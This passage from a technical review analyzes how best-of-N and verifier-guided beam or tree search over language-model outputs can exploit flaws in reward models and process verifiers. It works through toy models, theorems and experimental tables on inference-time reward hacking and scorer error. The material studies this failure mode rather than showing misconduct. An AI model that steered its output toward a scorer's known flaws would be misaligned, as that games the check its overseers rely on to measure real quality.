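If r is above 0, every extra sample raises expected quality, but a weaker scorer needs many more samples to reach the same quality. A scorer with r = 0.3 needs thousands of samples to match a scorer with r = 0.7 that uses 10.

The score still exaggerates the improvement. If the score is quality plus independent noise with the same spread, r is about 0.71. The best of 100 answers then scores 3.5 on average, but its quality is only 1.8. The other half of the score is overestimation caused by selection. Noise of this kind lowers α in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores, but it leaves β close to 0, so it cannot explain the decline they measured.

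### A rare answer that always scores highest

Now let one answer in 100 contain a flaw that lowers its quality to −1 but earns it a score of 5, which ordinary answers almost never reach. The other 99 behave as before, with r = 0.7. The chance of drawing no flawed answer in N samples is 0.99^N, so expected quality is

0.99^N × 0.7 × (expected highest score) − (1 − 0.99^N).

| N | Chance of drawing a flawed answer | Average proxy score | Expected quality |
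|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 14% | 2.19 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.81 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.99 | −0.98 |

The proxy score keeps rising as the search draws more samples, but quality peaks at 15. By 100 samples the whole gain is gone, and by 500 the search almost always returns a flawed answer.

A common test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the better of two random answers. The flaw would lower this scorer's result only slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%. A rarer flaw would delay the decline. With one flawed answer in 10,000, quality would peak at about 650 samples.

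The curve can turn down even if the flawed answers are no worse than average. If their quality averaged 0 and the scorer ranked them among themselves at random, expected quality would peak at 1.07, then drop to 0.64 at 100 samples and 0.01 at 500. The search would lose nearly all of its gain but would not do worse than a single sample.

### Quality along the score scale

In both examples, the result depends on how quality changes as scores rise. Best-of-N picks an answer from the top 1% of scores in 10% of cases when N is 10, in 63% when N is 100, and almost always when N is 500. The quality of a large search's output therefore depends on a small group of answers that a small search rarely reaches.

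*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. It set the proxy score equal to the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score went with a lower true score. The quality of the answers chosen by best-of-N eventually fell as N grew. Even when only the top 5% of answers had misleading scores, a softer selection rule tuned on the true scores achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N did at about 50 samples.

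The same work includes a theorem that average quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. That would leave four possible shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. The theorem is stated too broadly, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. It holds for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once along the score scale, but it can fail otherwise. For example, let u again be the share of answers that score below a given answer, and let that answer's quality be u − u^10 + 0.2u^100. The average quality of best-of-N is then

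N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + 0.2N/(N + 100).

This curve rises from 0.41 at N = 1 to 0.53 at N = 3, falls to 0.18 by N = 150, and then climbs slowly towards 0.20. The gold scores for the riddle in Gao and colleagues' experiment were similarly irregular. Averaging over many prompts can smooth out such turns.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an independent error. It proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all answers as the threshold rises.

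The result also holds for best-of-N. The winner is in effect a random draw from all the answers that would outscore the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises with N.

To see why the tail matters, consider an answer that scores 10. It could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the first combination is about 70 billion times likelier. If only the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails, the second is about 20,000 times likelier, so a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

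The proof divides the possible qualities of an answer that scores above a high threshold t into four ranges:

- **Very low quality.** The answer would need an error even larger than t, which is rarer still.
- **Ordinary quality.** The error's tail is so flat that an error of t − 1 is hardly likelier than one of t + 1. Slightly better answers therefore have almost no advantage, and the mix of qualities stays the same.
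- **Fairly high quality.** The answer needs both a fairly high quality and a fairly large error, and this combination is less likely than one extreme error.
- **Quality close to t.** Quality has the lighter tail, so this is much rarer than an error close to t.

Only the second range matters in the limit, and its average is the ordinary one.

If the scoring error is independent of an answer's quality, best-of-N cannot push average quality below that of a single sample, however heavy the error's tail. A better answer needs a smaller boost from the error to reach a given score, so high-scoring answers are on average at least as good as random ones. If best-of-N does worse than one sample, as in the example with a quality of −1, the size of the error must depend on the quality of the answer.

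Kwa and colleagues also proved that more search can raise the average quality of the selected answers without limit. This happens if the error is independent of quality, the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal curve's does, and quality has no upper limit. The proof extends the joint-normal result to cases where quality does not follow a normal curve.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers use in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original version. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. If training makes that answer appear once in every 1,000 answers, the average score rises by about 1, but the KL distance from the original model is only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2.

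To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that would get unusually high scores from the larger model. The highest-scoring string they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average Llama text, and Llama had a probability of about e^−1340 of writing it. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, because the search could cover only a tiny part of all possible strings.

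More search eventually stopped helping in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. That should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and Kwa's group thinks it happened because the errors depended on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal curve, and only mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, are scored with error. These errors are normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

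In this example, answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. For answers that score above 3, the average is only 0.34, because 97% of them are mediocre answers with a lucky error. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for ever higher scores, but the average climbs back towards 1, the top of the mediocre range.) The Atari agents had a similar problem, because their value estimates were noisiest for the actions they rarely took.

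Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also recommend caution when tails are heavy, but they define "heavy" differently. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and call the tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), so 1% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 0.5, and 56% do when κ = 4.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that best-of-N suits the first case, where high scores are rare and worth searching for, and that a more cautious rule suits the second. They estimate κ separately for each prompt. They base their conclusion on a comparison of upper bounds on each rule's loss, but the rule with the lower bound does not always have the lower loss. The overall distribution of scores also cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are right.

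### How much a small average error can cost

Developers often judge a scorer by its average error on ordinary answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-N with a scorer whose mean squared error is ε². They proved that for any N up to about 1/ε², there is a problem on which best-of-N loses about √(N·ε²) in quality, apart from logarithmic factors.

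In the simplest construction, each sample has a 1/(2N) chance of being one particular bad answer. The scorer overrates this answer by √(N·ε²), giving it the highest score. This large error adds only ε²/2 to the mean squared error because the answer is so rare. But N samples have a 39% chance of including it, and best-of-N then always picks it. The table shows the result for ε = 0.01 when quality runs from 0 to 1.

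| N | Frequency of the bad answer | Amount by which the scorer overrates it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Each row describes a different problem, built for that value of N, so the theorem doesn't mean that the loss on a single problem keeps growing with the square root of N. If the flawed answer stays the same as N grows, as in the earlier example, the loss levels off once the search almost always finds that answer. The theorem does show that a low average error doesn't guarantee that a large search is safe.

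Huang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss. One term in it, for the risk of not finding a good answer, shrinks roughly as 1/N. Another, for the risk of picking an overrated answer, grows as √(N·ε²). Even with the best N, the total loss can be about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses about ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The researchers propose a more cautious selection rule that achieves the lower loss. If answers are simply right or wrong, though, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the best possible.

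In their experiments, the harm depended strongly on the reward model. They generated answers with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used each of four reward models to select the best of 8,192. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample. They took the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
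|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the smallest reward model gave worse results than taking a single sample, and its drop on MMLU was about as large as the margin of error. The other three still helped at 8,192 samples, although a smaller search might have helped more.

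### Right and wrong answers compete for the highest score

For questions with a correct answer, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues call this tail competition. If scores follow a normal curve, the highest of n scores is roughly

average + spread × √(2 ln n),

where the spread is the standard deviation. The difference between the two averages stays fixed as n grows, but the second term keeps growing. The group with the larger spread therefore wins in the end, even if its average is lower. At the start, when N goes from 1 to 2, only the averages matter.

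| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls |

In the second case, the two highest scores are about equal when

N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

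Small changes in spread can move this point, N*, a long way. Suppose right answers have an average score of 2 and a spread of 1, and wrong answers have an average score of 0. N* is about 7 if the wrong answers have a spread of 2, but about 3,000 if their spread is 1.5. The formula leaves out the share of answers that are right, so it gives only a rough estimate of where accuracy peaks.

This sensitivity may help explain why reward models behave so differently on the same benchmark. Yano's group reports averages and spreads for the scores of right and wrong GSM8K answers written by a Llama 3 model. These figures imply an N* of roughly 20 for the reward model RAMO and more than a billion for a Skywork model based on Llama, which is far beyond any practical search. Individual problems can differ widely from these overall figures.

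In 71% of the cases examined, right answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. The normal-curve theory predicts that accuracy will eventually decline in all of these cases. Yet with the smallest Skywork model, accuracy over the whole collection rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192. One likely reason is that many of the turning points lie beyond 8,192 samples. Real scores also often depart from a normal curve. In a statistical test on one set of MATH answers, a normal curve fit this model's scores acceptably on 45% of problems for right answers and 23% for wrong answers.

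The overall rise also hides large losses. In the cases where accuracy declined, it fell from 15.8% at 32 samples to 3.7% at 8,192. These cases were selected because their accuracy fell, so the drop is not separate evidence for the theory.

Even when right answers outnumber wrong ones among the highest scores, the chance of failure can shrink slowly as N grows. With an exact checker, it shrinks exponentially. Yano's group found that with normally distributed scores from an imperfect scorer, it shrinks only about as fast as a power of N.

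The theory also leads to a rule for when to stop sampling, which can be applied without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores so far. It treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of right answers and the other as the scores of wrong ones. If the wrong-answer curve has the larger spread, the program estimates N* and stops once it has drawn that many samples. The table shows accuracy with a limit of 8,192 samples per problem.

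| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with stopping | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, with stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

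Stopping early mainly saves computation. When accuracy declines with more samples, stopping early recovers only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, for example, accuracy at the stopping point is 7.9%, half of what it was at 32 samples.

The rule can also treat wrong answers as right, because wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. Stopping does harm mainly if right answers also have the larger spread, as they did in 1.4% of cases, because accuracy would then recover with a longer search. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point would reduce that 1.4% to 0.4%, but the rule would then apply to fewer of the cases where it helps.

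### Win rate instead of average quality

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-N more favorably by measuring success with the win rate. This is the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh sample from the same generator, with a tie counting as half a win. They argue that the win rate suits open-ended tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but nobody can observe quality as a number.

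They also measure the scorer's error differently, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers. Multiplying every score by 10 can increase the mean squared error even though best-of-N still picks the same answer, but it doesn't change the share of wrongly ranked pairs.

Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so disagreements between the scorer and the true ranking can become at most N times as common. Sriraman and Block use this to show that, up to a logarithmic factor, the loss in win rate is at most about N times the pairwise error, plus a term for the risk of not finding a good answer. They also prove that no other selection method can guarantee a much better result than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

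This does not contradict the result of Huang and colleagues. Their lower bounds rely on rare answers that strongly affect average quality. Such answers have little effect on the win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

The guarantee is weak for scorers with ordinary error rates. The jointly normal scorer with r = 0.7 ranks 25% of pairs wrongly, so the upper limit on the loss reaches 100% by four samples and becomes uninformative. Yet more search with that scorer always helps. The pairwise error rate doesn't measure whether the mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated among the highest scores.

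Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a large search can also reduce the win rate. In the example where one answer in 100 has a quality of −1 and always scores highest, the win rate rises from 50% for a single sample to about 74% at N = 10, then falls to 44% at N = 100 and 17% at N = 500.

The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a search is worthwhile at all. If the flawed answers had a quality of −100 instead of −1, best-of-10 would still have a win rate of about 72%. But its average quality would be −8.6, compared with −1 for a single sample, because it would return a flawed answer nearly 10% of the time instead of 1%. The win rate is therefore a poor guide when a rare bad answer can do serious damage.

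## From 2024: step-by-step search guided by a verifier

Step-by-step search uses its scorer after every step, so a good scorer can help much more than in best-of-N, and a bad one can do damage earlier. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the generator gets each step right half the time. One attempt succeeds 3% of the time, and four independent attempts include a correct solution 12% of the time. A search that writes four candidates for each step and keeps one produces about the same amount of text. If its scorer keeps a correct step whenever there is one, the search succeeds 72% of the time. If the scorer does so in only 90% of cases, success drops to 43%, and at 70% it drops to 12%, no better than four unguided attempts with a perfect checker at the end.

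### Beam search leads at small budgets

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition problems from MATH. A PaLM 2 model wrote the solutions, and the same process reward model guided both methods. Beam search was clearly more accurate at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers per problem, and it often fell behind best-of-N.

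The researchers then sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. The returned answers got worse in absolute terms, which is finding (a) in the earlier list. On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

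Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer rates most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further search mainly amplifies the features it wrongly rewards. Some solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. These examples show what the scorer overrated, but not how much of the decline they caused. On harder problems, the generator rarely writes a correct solution unaided, so the scorer's guidance can help more.

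Using the method that worked best at each difficulty level came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 16 answers instead of 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 answers per problem used to estimate difficulty.

Lookahead search, which rates a step by where its continuation leads, generally did worst at a given budget. The researchers attribute this to its extra computation and its stronger exploitation of the scorer, but the comparison can't separate the two. Looking three steps ahead makes each candidate count four times, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates. Lookahead could therefore do worse even if it rated every step more accurately.

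### Discarding every correct path

Yu and colleagues measured coverage instead of the accuracy of a single returned answer. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided each with two kinds of verifier. The first is trained on final answers and estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The second is a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of step labels made from rollouts.

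On MATH, search guided by the outcome-trained verifier started ahead of unguided sampling, but unguided sampling overtook it at 4 completed answers and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. When the process reward model guided the search, unguided sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32. The next table shows how many percentage points of coverage DeepSeekMath gained or lost with guided search compared with unguided sampling.

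| MATH difficulty level | Outcome-trained verifier, 1 answer | Outcome-trained verifier, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers left level 5 out of the training data, the outcome-guided search fell 32.8 points behind on that level, compared with 23.9 when level 5 was included.

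These are shortfalls in coverage, finding (b), not declines in the quality of a final answer. A user who wants one answer would still need a way to pick it from the 32, so the extra coverage from unguided sampling helps only if that method is reliable.

This difference in measurement may also explain why the two studies' findings on problem difficulty seem to conflict. Snell's group found beam search most harmful on easy problems, while Yu's group found the largest shortfalls on harder ones. Correct answers are rarer on hard problems, and under coverage, unguided sampling is counted as solving a problem if just one of its 32 answers is correct, even if no scorer could have picked it out.

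To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined outcome-guided runs that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier discarded all the valid partial solutions at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid ones at some step. The labels are imperfect because a flawed partial solution can still lead to the right answer by luck, and a sound one can fail on every attempt.

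With the beam width fixed at 8, generating more candidates did not raise coverage and sometimes lowered it. The researchers also tested the first step alone with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates increased, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept growing, but the share in which the verifier kept a valid one grew only slightly, leveled off or fell.

### Beam width and a noisy scorer

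In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (March 2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Atari study, tested whether a better scorer allows a wider beam. They used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. At beam width k, the search extends each of k partial answers in k ways, then keeps the k candidates with the highest scores out of k². A width of 1 is ordinary sampling with no selection.

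One scorer was the generator's own perplexity, which is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. The search favored text with low perplexity, much as translation systems favor probable translations. The other scorer was a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
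|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, widening the beam to 4 lowered Llama's result by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and did not change Qwen's. With the process reward model, all three generators improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are uncertain because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

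Mistral gained most from the reward model. It may have done so because it was the weakest generator and had the most room to improve, or because the reward model was built on Mistral 7B. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that a process reward model trained on one generator's solutions often scores another generator's solutions inaccurately. The experiment on MR-BEN does not separate the two explanations.

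The researchers explain the results with a simple model of one selection step. Among n candidates, one is right, and its quality is higher than that of the others by D. Each score equals quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates is inflated by roughly s√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the single right candidate gets no such boost. The inflation equals the quality gap when

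n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²).

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* treats this n as the largest useful number of candidates and predicts that searching more candidates than that will make results worse. If D equals s, the limit is 2.6 candidates. A width of 4, which means 16 candidates, requires D to be at least 2.33 times s.

Under the model's assumptions, the right candidate scores highest with probability equal to the average of Φ(Z + D/s)^(n − 1), where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution. To test the limit, the next table compares this probability with the chance of picking the right candidate at random.

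| Candidates | Random pick is right | Top-scored candidate is right, D = s | Top-scored candidate is right, D exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 70% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 70% |

With D equal to s, both pools are larger than the limit of 2.6, yet picking the highest score is still much better than picking at random. The limit is the pool size at which the best wrong score equals the right candidate's average score, according to a formula that overstates the inflation. Even if the right candidate only tends to score about as high as the best of 15 wrong ones, it will get the top score far more often than a random pick would select it.

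The rate falls from 55% to 26% because the larger pool contains a smaller share of right candidates. In a real search, a larger sample from the same generator should contain more right candidates as well as more wrong ones. If a quarter of all candidates are right and D equals s, picking the highest-scoring candidate succeeds 25% of the time with one candidate, 45% with four and 64% with 16. As in the earlier joint-normal calculation, ordinary noise slows the improvement from a larger sample but doesn't reverse it.

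Noise of this kind therefore cannot make a wider beam worse than single-sample decoding. If the losses of Llama and Mistral are real, the scores must have been biased, for example because low perplexity favored fluent or repetitive steps that were wrong. This is a deduction from the model's assumptions, not a published finding. The paper attributes the losses to noise.

Its closer look at individual searches does not establish why wider search lowered accuracy. With Mistral on high-school biology, accuracy fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. The researchers examined 25 questions that only the narrower search answered correctly, and the wide search's wrong answers consistently had better scores. But a search that maximizes a score will usually find a better-scoring answer, whatever causes its mistakes. The top two candidates' scores were also less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of selections.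 Such close scores could make many choices nearly random, which would explain a lack of benefit from wider search but not a drop in accuracy.

The results with the process reward model don't locate a turning point either, because accuracy was highest at width 4, the largest width tested. At that width, a single run on one subject took about a week on one A100 processor.

### Small errors over many steps

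In a longer solution, scoring errors can misdirect the search at more steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a generator that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Any string without a *c* is acceptable, and an ideal sampler would return all acceptable strings equally often. The scorer is exact, except that it slightly overrates any partial string ending in *a*. A sampler that chooses each letter in proportion to these scores therefore chooses *a* slightly too often.

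If the scorer overrates these partial strings by 10%, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters then has about 52 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice when the standard deviation is 5. A string of 10,000 letters has an average of 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50, so almost none of the output looks like a typical string from the ideal sampler. The distortion, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length.

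The bias distorts the mix of outputs in this example, but every string is still acceptable. The bias would reduce accuracy if the overrated choice led to worse answers.

In a second example, the scores are correct but arrive one step late. They don't help choose the next step, but they show whether the previous one was a mistake. Only a search that can return to an earlier step can use that information.

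The researchers' method, VGB, moves back and forth at random through the tree of partial answers. The chance of taking a particular next step is proportional to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the score of the partial answer it produces, and the chance of moving back is proportional to the current partial answer's score. Suppose a partial answer scores 0.8, but its two equally likely next steps lead to scores of only 0.1 and 0.3. The forward weights are 0.05 and 0.15 and the backward weight is 0.8, so the method moves back 80% of the time. If the partial answer had scored 0.2, the average of the two scores that follow, the method would move back half the time. When a partial answer's score is too high, the lower scores after it therefore make the method more likely to back out.

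Rohatgi and colleagues proved that VGB's complete answers converge to the ideal mix, whatever their length, if every intermediate score is within a constant factor of its true value and the final check is exact. In the version they analyzed first, the number of moves needed grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length. They also proved that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee based only on a limit on the scorer's mean squared error. This resembles the result for best-of-N, where the average error could be small despite a rare but harmful error.

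The experiments were small. On strings of 32 brackets that had to match, no setting of the competing methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB produced a more faithful mix of lengths than forward-only sampling, but did not clearly improve the mix of data types. It usually needed more computation. None of the tests measured accuracy on mathematical problems.

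The same work shows that beam search can fail even with an exact process verifier. One reason is that the verifier scores a step by the average result of continuing from it, while finding the best answer depends on the highest result. Suppose one first step always leads to an answer worth 0.6, and another leads to answers worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The exact scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so a beam of width 1 keeps the step scored 0.6 and can never find an answer worth 1.

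### A guarantee with a strong assumption

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) gives a guarantee for a different kind of beam search. This search ranks partial answers by the generator's probability, estimated from repeated samples, and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers.

Ordinary beam search can need many samples at each step, because unlikely tokens sometimes appear by chance and take up places in the beam. In one constructed problem where the right token has a probability of 1 in 50, the search loses the right answer at least half the time with up to 156 samples per step. For a probability of 1 in N, the number of samples needed grows with the square of N. If the search first removes tokens that appear too rarely, the number grows almost in proportion to N.

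The possible loss of quality has two parts. The chance that the search drops the right answer shrinks exponentially as it draws more samples per step. The part due to the reward model does not shrink with more samples or a wider beam. Apart from a small term for the error on the right answer itself, it is

2√(C·ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C is 1 divided by the generator's probability of writing the right answer. If the generator has an 80% chance of choosing the right token at each of 20 steps, C is about 87. With ε = 0.01, the loss can reach 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 40 steps, the formula gives more than 1 and guarantees nothing. He and colleagues also constructed problems on which the loss really is about this large, up to a constant factor.

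The guarantee assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is more probable than any other beginning. Murray and Chiang's example breaks this condition if "an autogyro" is the right translation of "un hélicoptère", because "a" is a more probable first word than "an". Without the assumption, the researchers give a problem on which a beam of width 1 loses the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The theorem is therefore of little use in cases where the generator systematically prefers a wrong beginning, as Llama and Mistral may have done. The main experiments used a simulated language model.

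### Backtracking and wider beams in late 2026

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WLTS, a tree search that limits how many partial answers it keeps at each depth. Ordinary tree search can use most of its budget on the first few steps, because the number of branches multiplies at every level. Once a level is full, WLTS has to go deeper, but it still compares partial answers at different depths and can return to an earlier one if later ones score poorly.

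The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-14B on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and a set of logic puzzles. The figures in parentheses are thousands of tokens generated per problem.

| Budget setting | Best-of-N | Beam search | Monte Carlo tree search | WLTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.0% (4.0) | 35.8% (4.3) | 38.7% (32.9) | 38.3% (5.6) |
| Second | 37.3% (8.6) | 39.5% (9.9) | 41.0% (65.0) | 42.5% (12.6) |
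| Third | 38.3% (17.2) | 41.3% (20.8) | 41.2% (115.4) | 45.7% (29.7) |
| Fourth | 38.8% (36.4) | 40.7% (47.9) | not tested | not tested |

Beam search improved until the last increase in budget, when it fell by 0.6 points. A drop that small could be due to chance, but Xu and colleagues attribute it to irreversible pruning, which can leave the beam full of minor variants of the same mistaken beginning.

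Backtracking alone explains little of WLTS's advantage. A basic version scored 41.7% with 20.9 thousand tokens, compared with 41.3% for beam search with almost the same number. After finishing an answer, the full version also deletes the other partial answers that share its first step, which makes room for different approaches. It stops when two finished answers agree. These two features raised accuracy to 45.7%, though the first depends on being able to go back and start a new branch.

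WLTS returned to an earlier step at least once in nearly all the competition problems it solved. This is weak evidence that the returns were necessary, because the method routinely moves between branches. But in 19 of the 111 solved problems, it reached a wrong final answer before finding the right one. Beam search could not have recovered this way if it had already dropped the right path.

The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of search method. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and a specialized process reward model as the scorer, beam search averaged 56.9% and WLTS 62.4% on four other benchmarks. When Llama judged its own steps instead, the averages fell by 14 to 17 points, to 42.5% and 45.1%. With the same scorer, the search methods differed by at most about 8 points.

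*Look Ahead* (Zeer, Shbib and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger drop with a wider beam in a robotics experiment from the same month. The experiment used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A fixed controller, which is not a language model, proposes a short series of movements. The search tries variations in a copy of the simulator and ranks them by how much the block overlaps the target.

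Beam search with a width of 4 raised the success rate from 0% to 18%. Doubling the width to 8 reduced it to 10% and nearly doubled the running time. Each setting had only 50 episodes, so success fell from nine episodes to five, which could easily be chance. The average reward also fell, from 103.2 to 92.2. The simulator predicted the result of every movement correctly, so any harm from the wider search would have to come from the score. A movement that covers more of the target now may make it harder to finish later because of where it leaves the block. Zeer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it.

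### Which game-tree explanations apply

**Branching** is the game-tree factor with the most direct evidence. In games, more moves per position magnified both the gains and the losses from deeper search. Language-model experiments show a similar split. When Yu's group kept the beam width fixed, more candidates per step did not help and sometimes hurt. On MR-BEN, increasing the beam width and the number of candidates together helped with a process reward model but not with perplexity. Neither study varied branching and scorer quality separately enough to show where more branching stops helping.

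No study has cleanly tested the effect of **search depth**. Snell's group counted lookahead's extra computation against its budget, so lookahead had fewer candidates than beam search. In PushT, searches to depths of 2, 4 and 8 gave the same success rate and average reward when the number of candidates and the beam width stayed the same. Nguyen and Ramanujan found a decline for Monte Carlo tree search in constructed games, but in Xu's results accuracy rose slightly as the budget more than tripled.

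There is some indirect evidence that **error changes with depth**. Deeper search helps in many games because positions further down are easier to judge. If the same is true of language-model answers, a scorer should judge a finished answer more reliably than a partial one. Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution once and ranked it by the verifier's score for the finished version. The search then kept a valid path 1.7 percentage points more often on MATH and 6.0 points more often on unfamiliar level 4 problems. This improvement fits the explanation from games, but the score for one random completion also depends on how well the generator happened to continue.

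**Similarity between neighbors** may work differently in language-model search. It helps a game program because an error that affects all the available moves equally doesn't change their order. Partial answers that share a beginning probably share errors in the same way, though these studies did not measure how strongly. But if the whole beam shares one mistaken beginning, no later choice can repair it, a problem that matters less when choosing a single chess move. In Xu's experiment, deleting relatives of finished answers raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.9% but also doubled the number of tokens.

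Granularity is still only an analogy. Most reward models return a probability with many possible values, so exact ties should be rare. The close perplexity scores on MR-BEN are different from exact ties, because even a scorer with thousands of distinct values can give two candidates nearly equal scores. None of these experiments varied the number of values a scorer could return.

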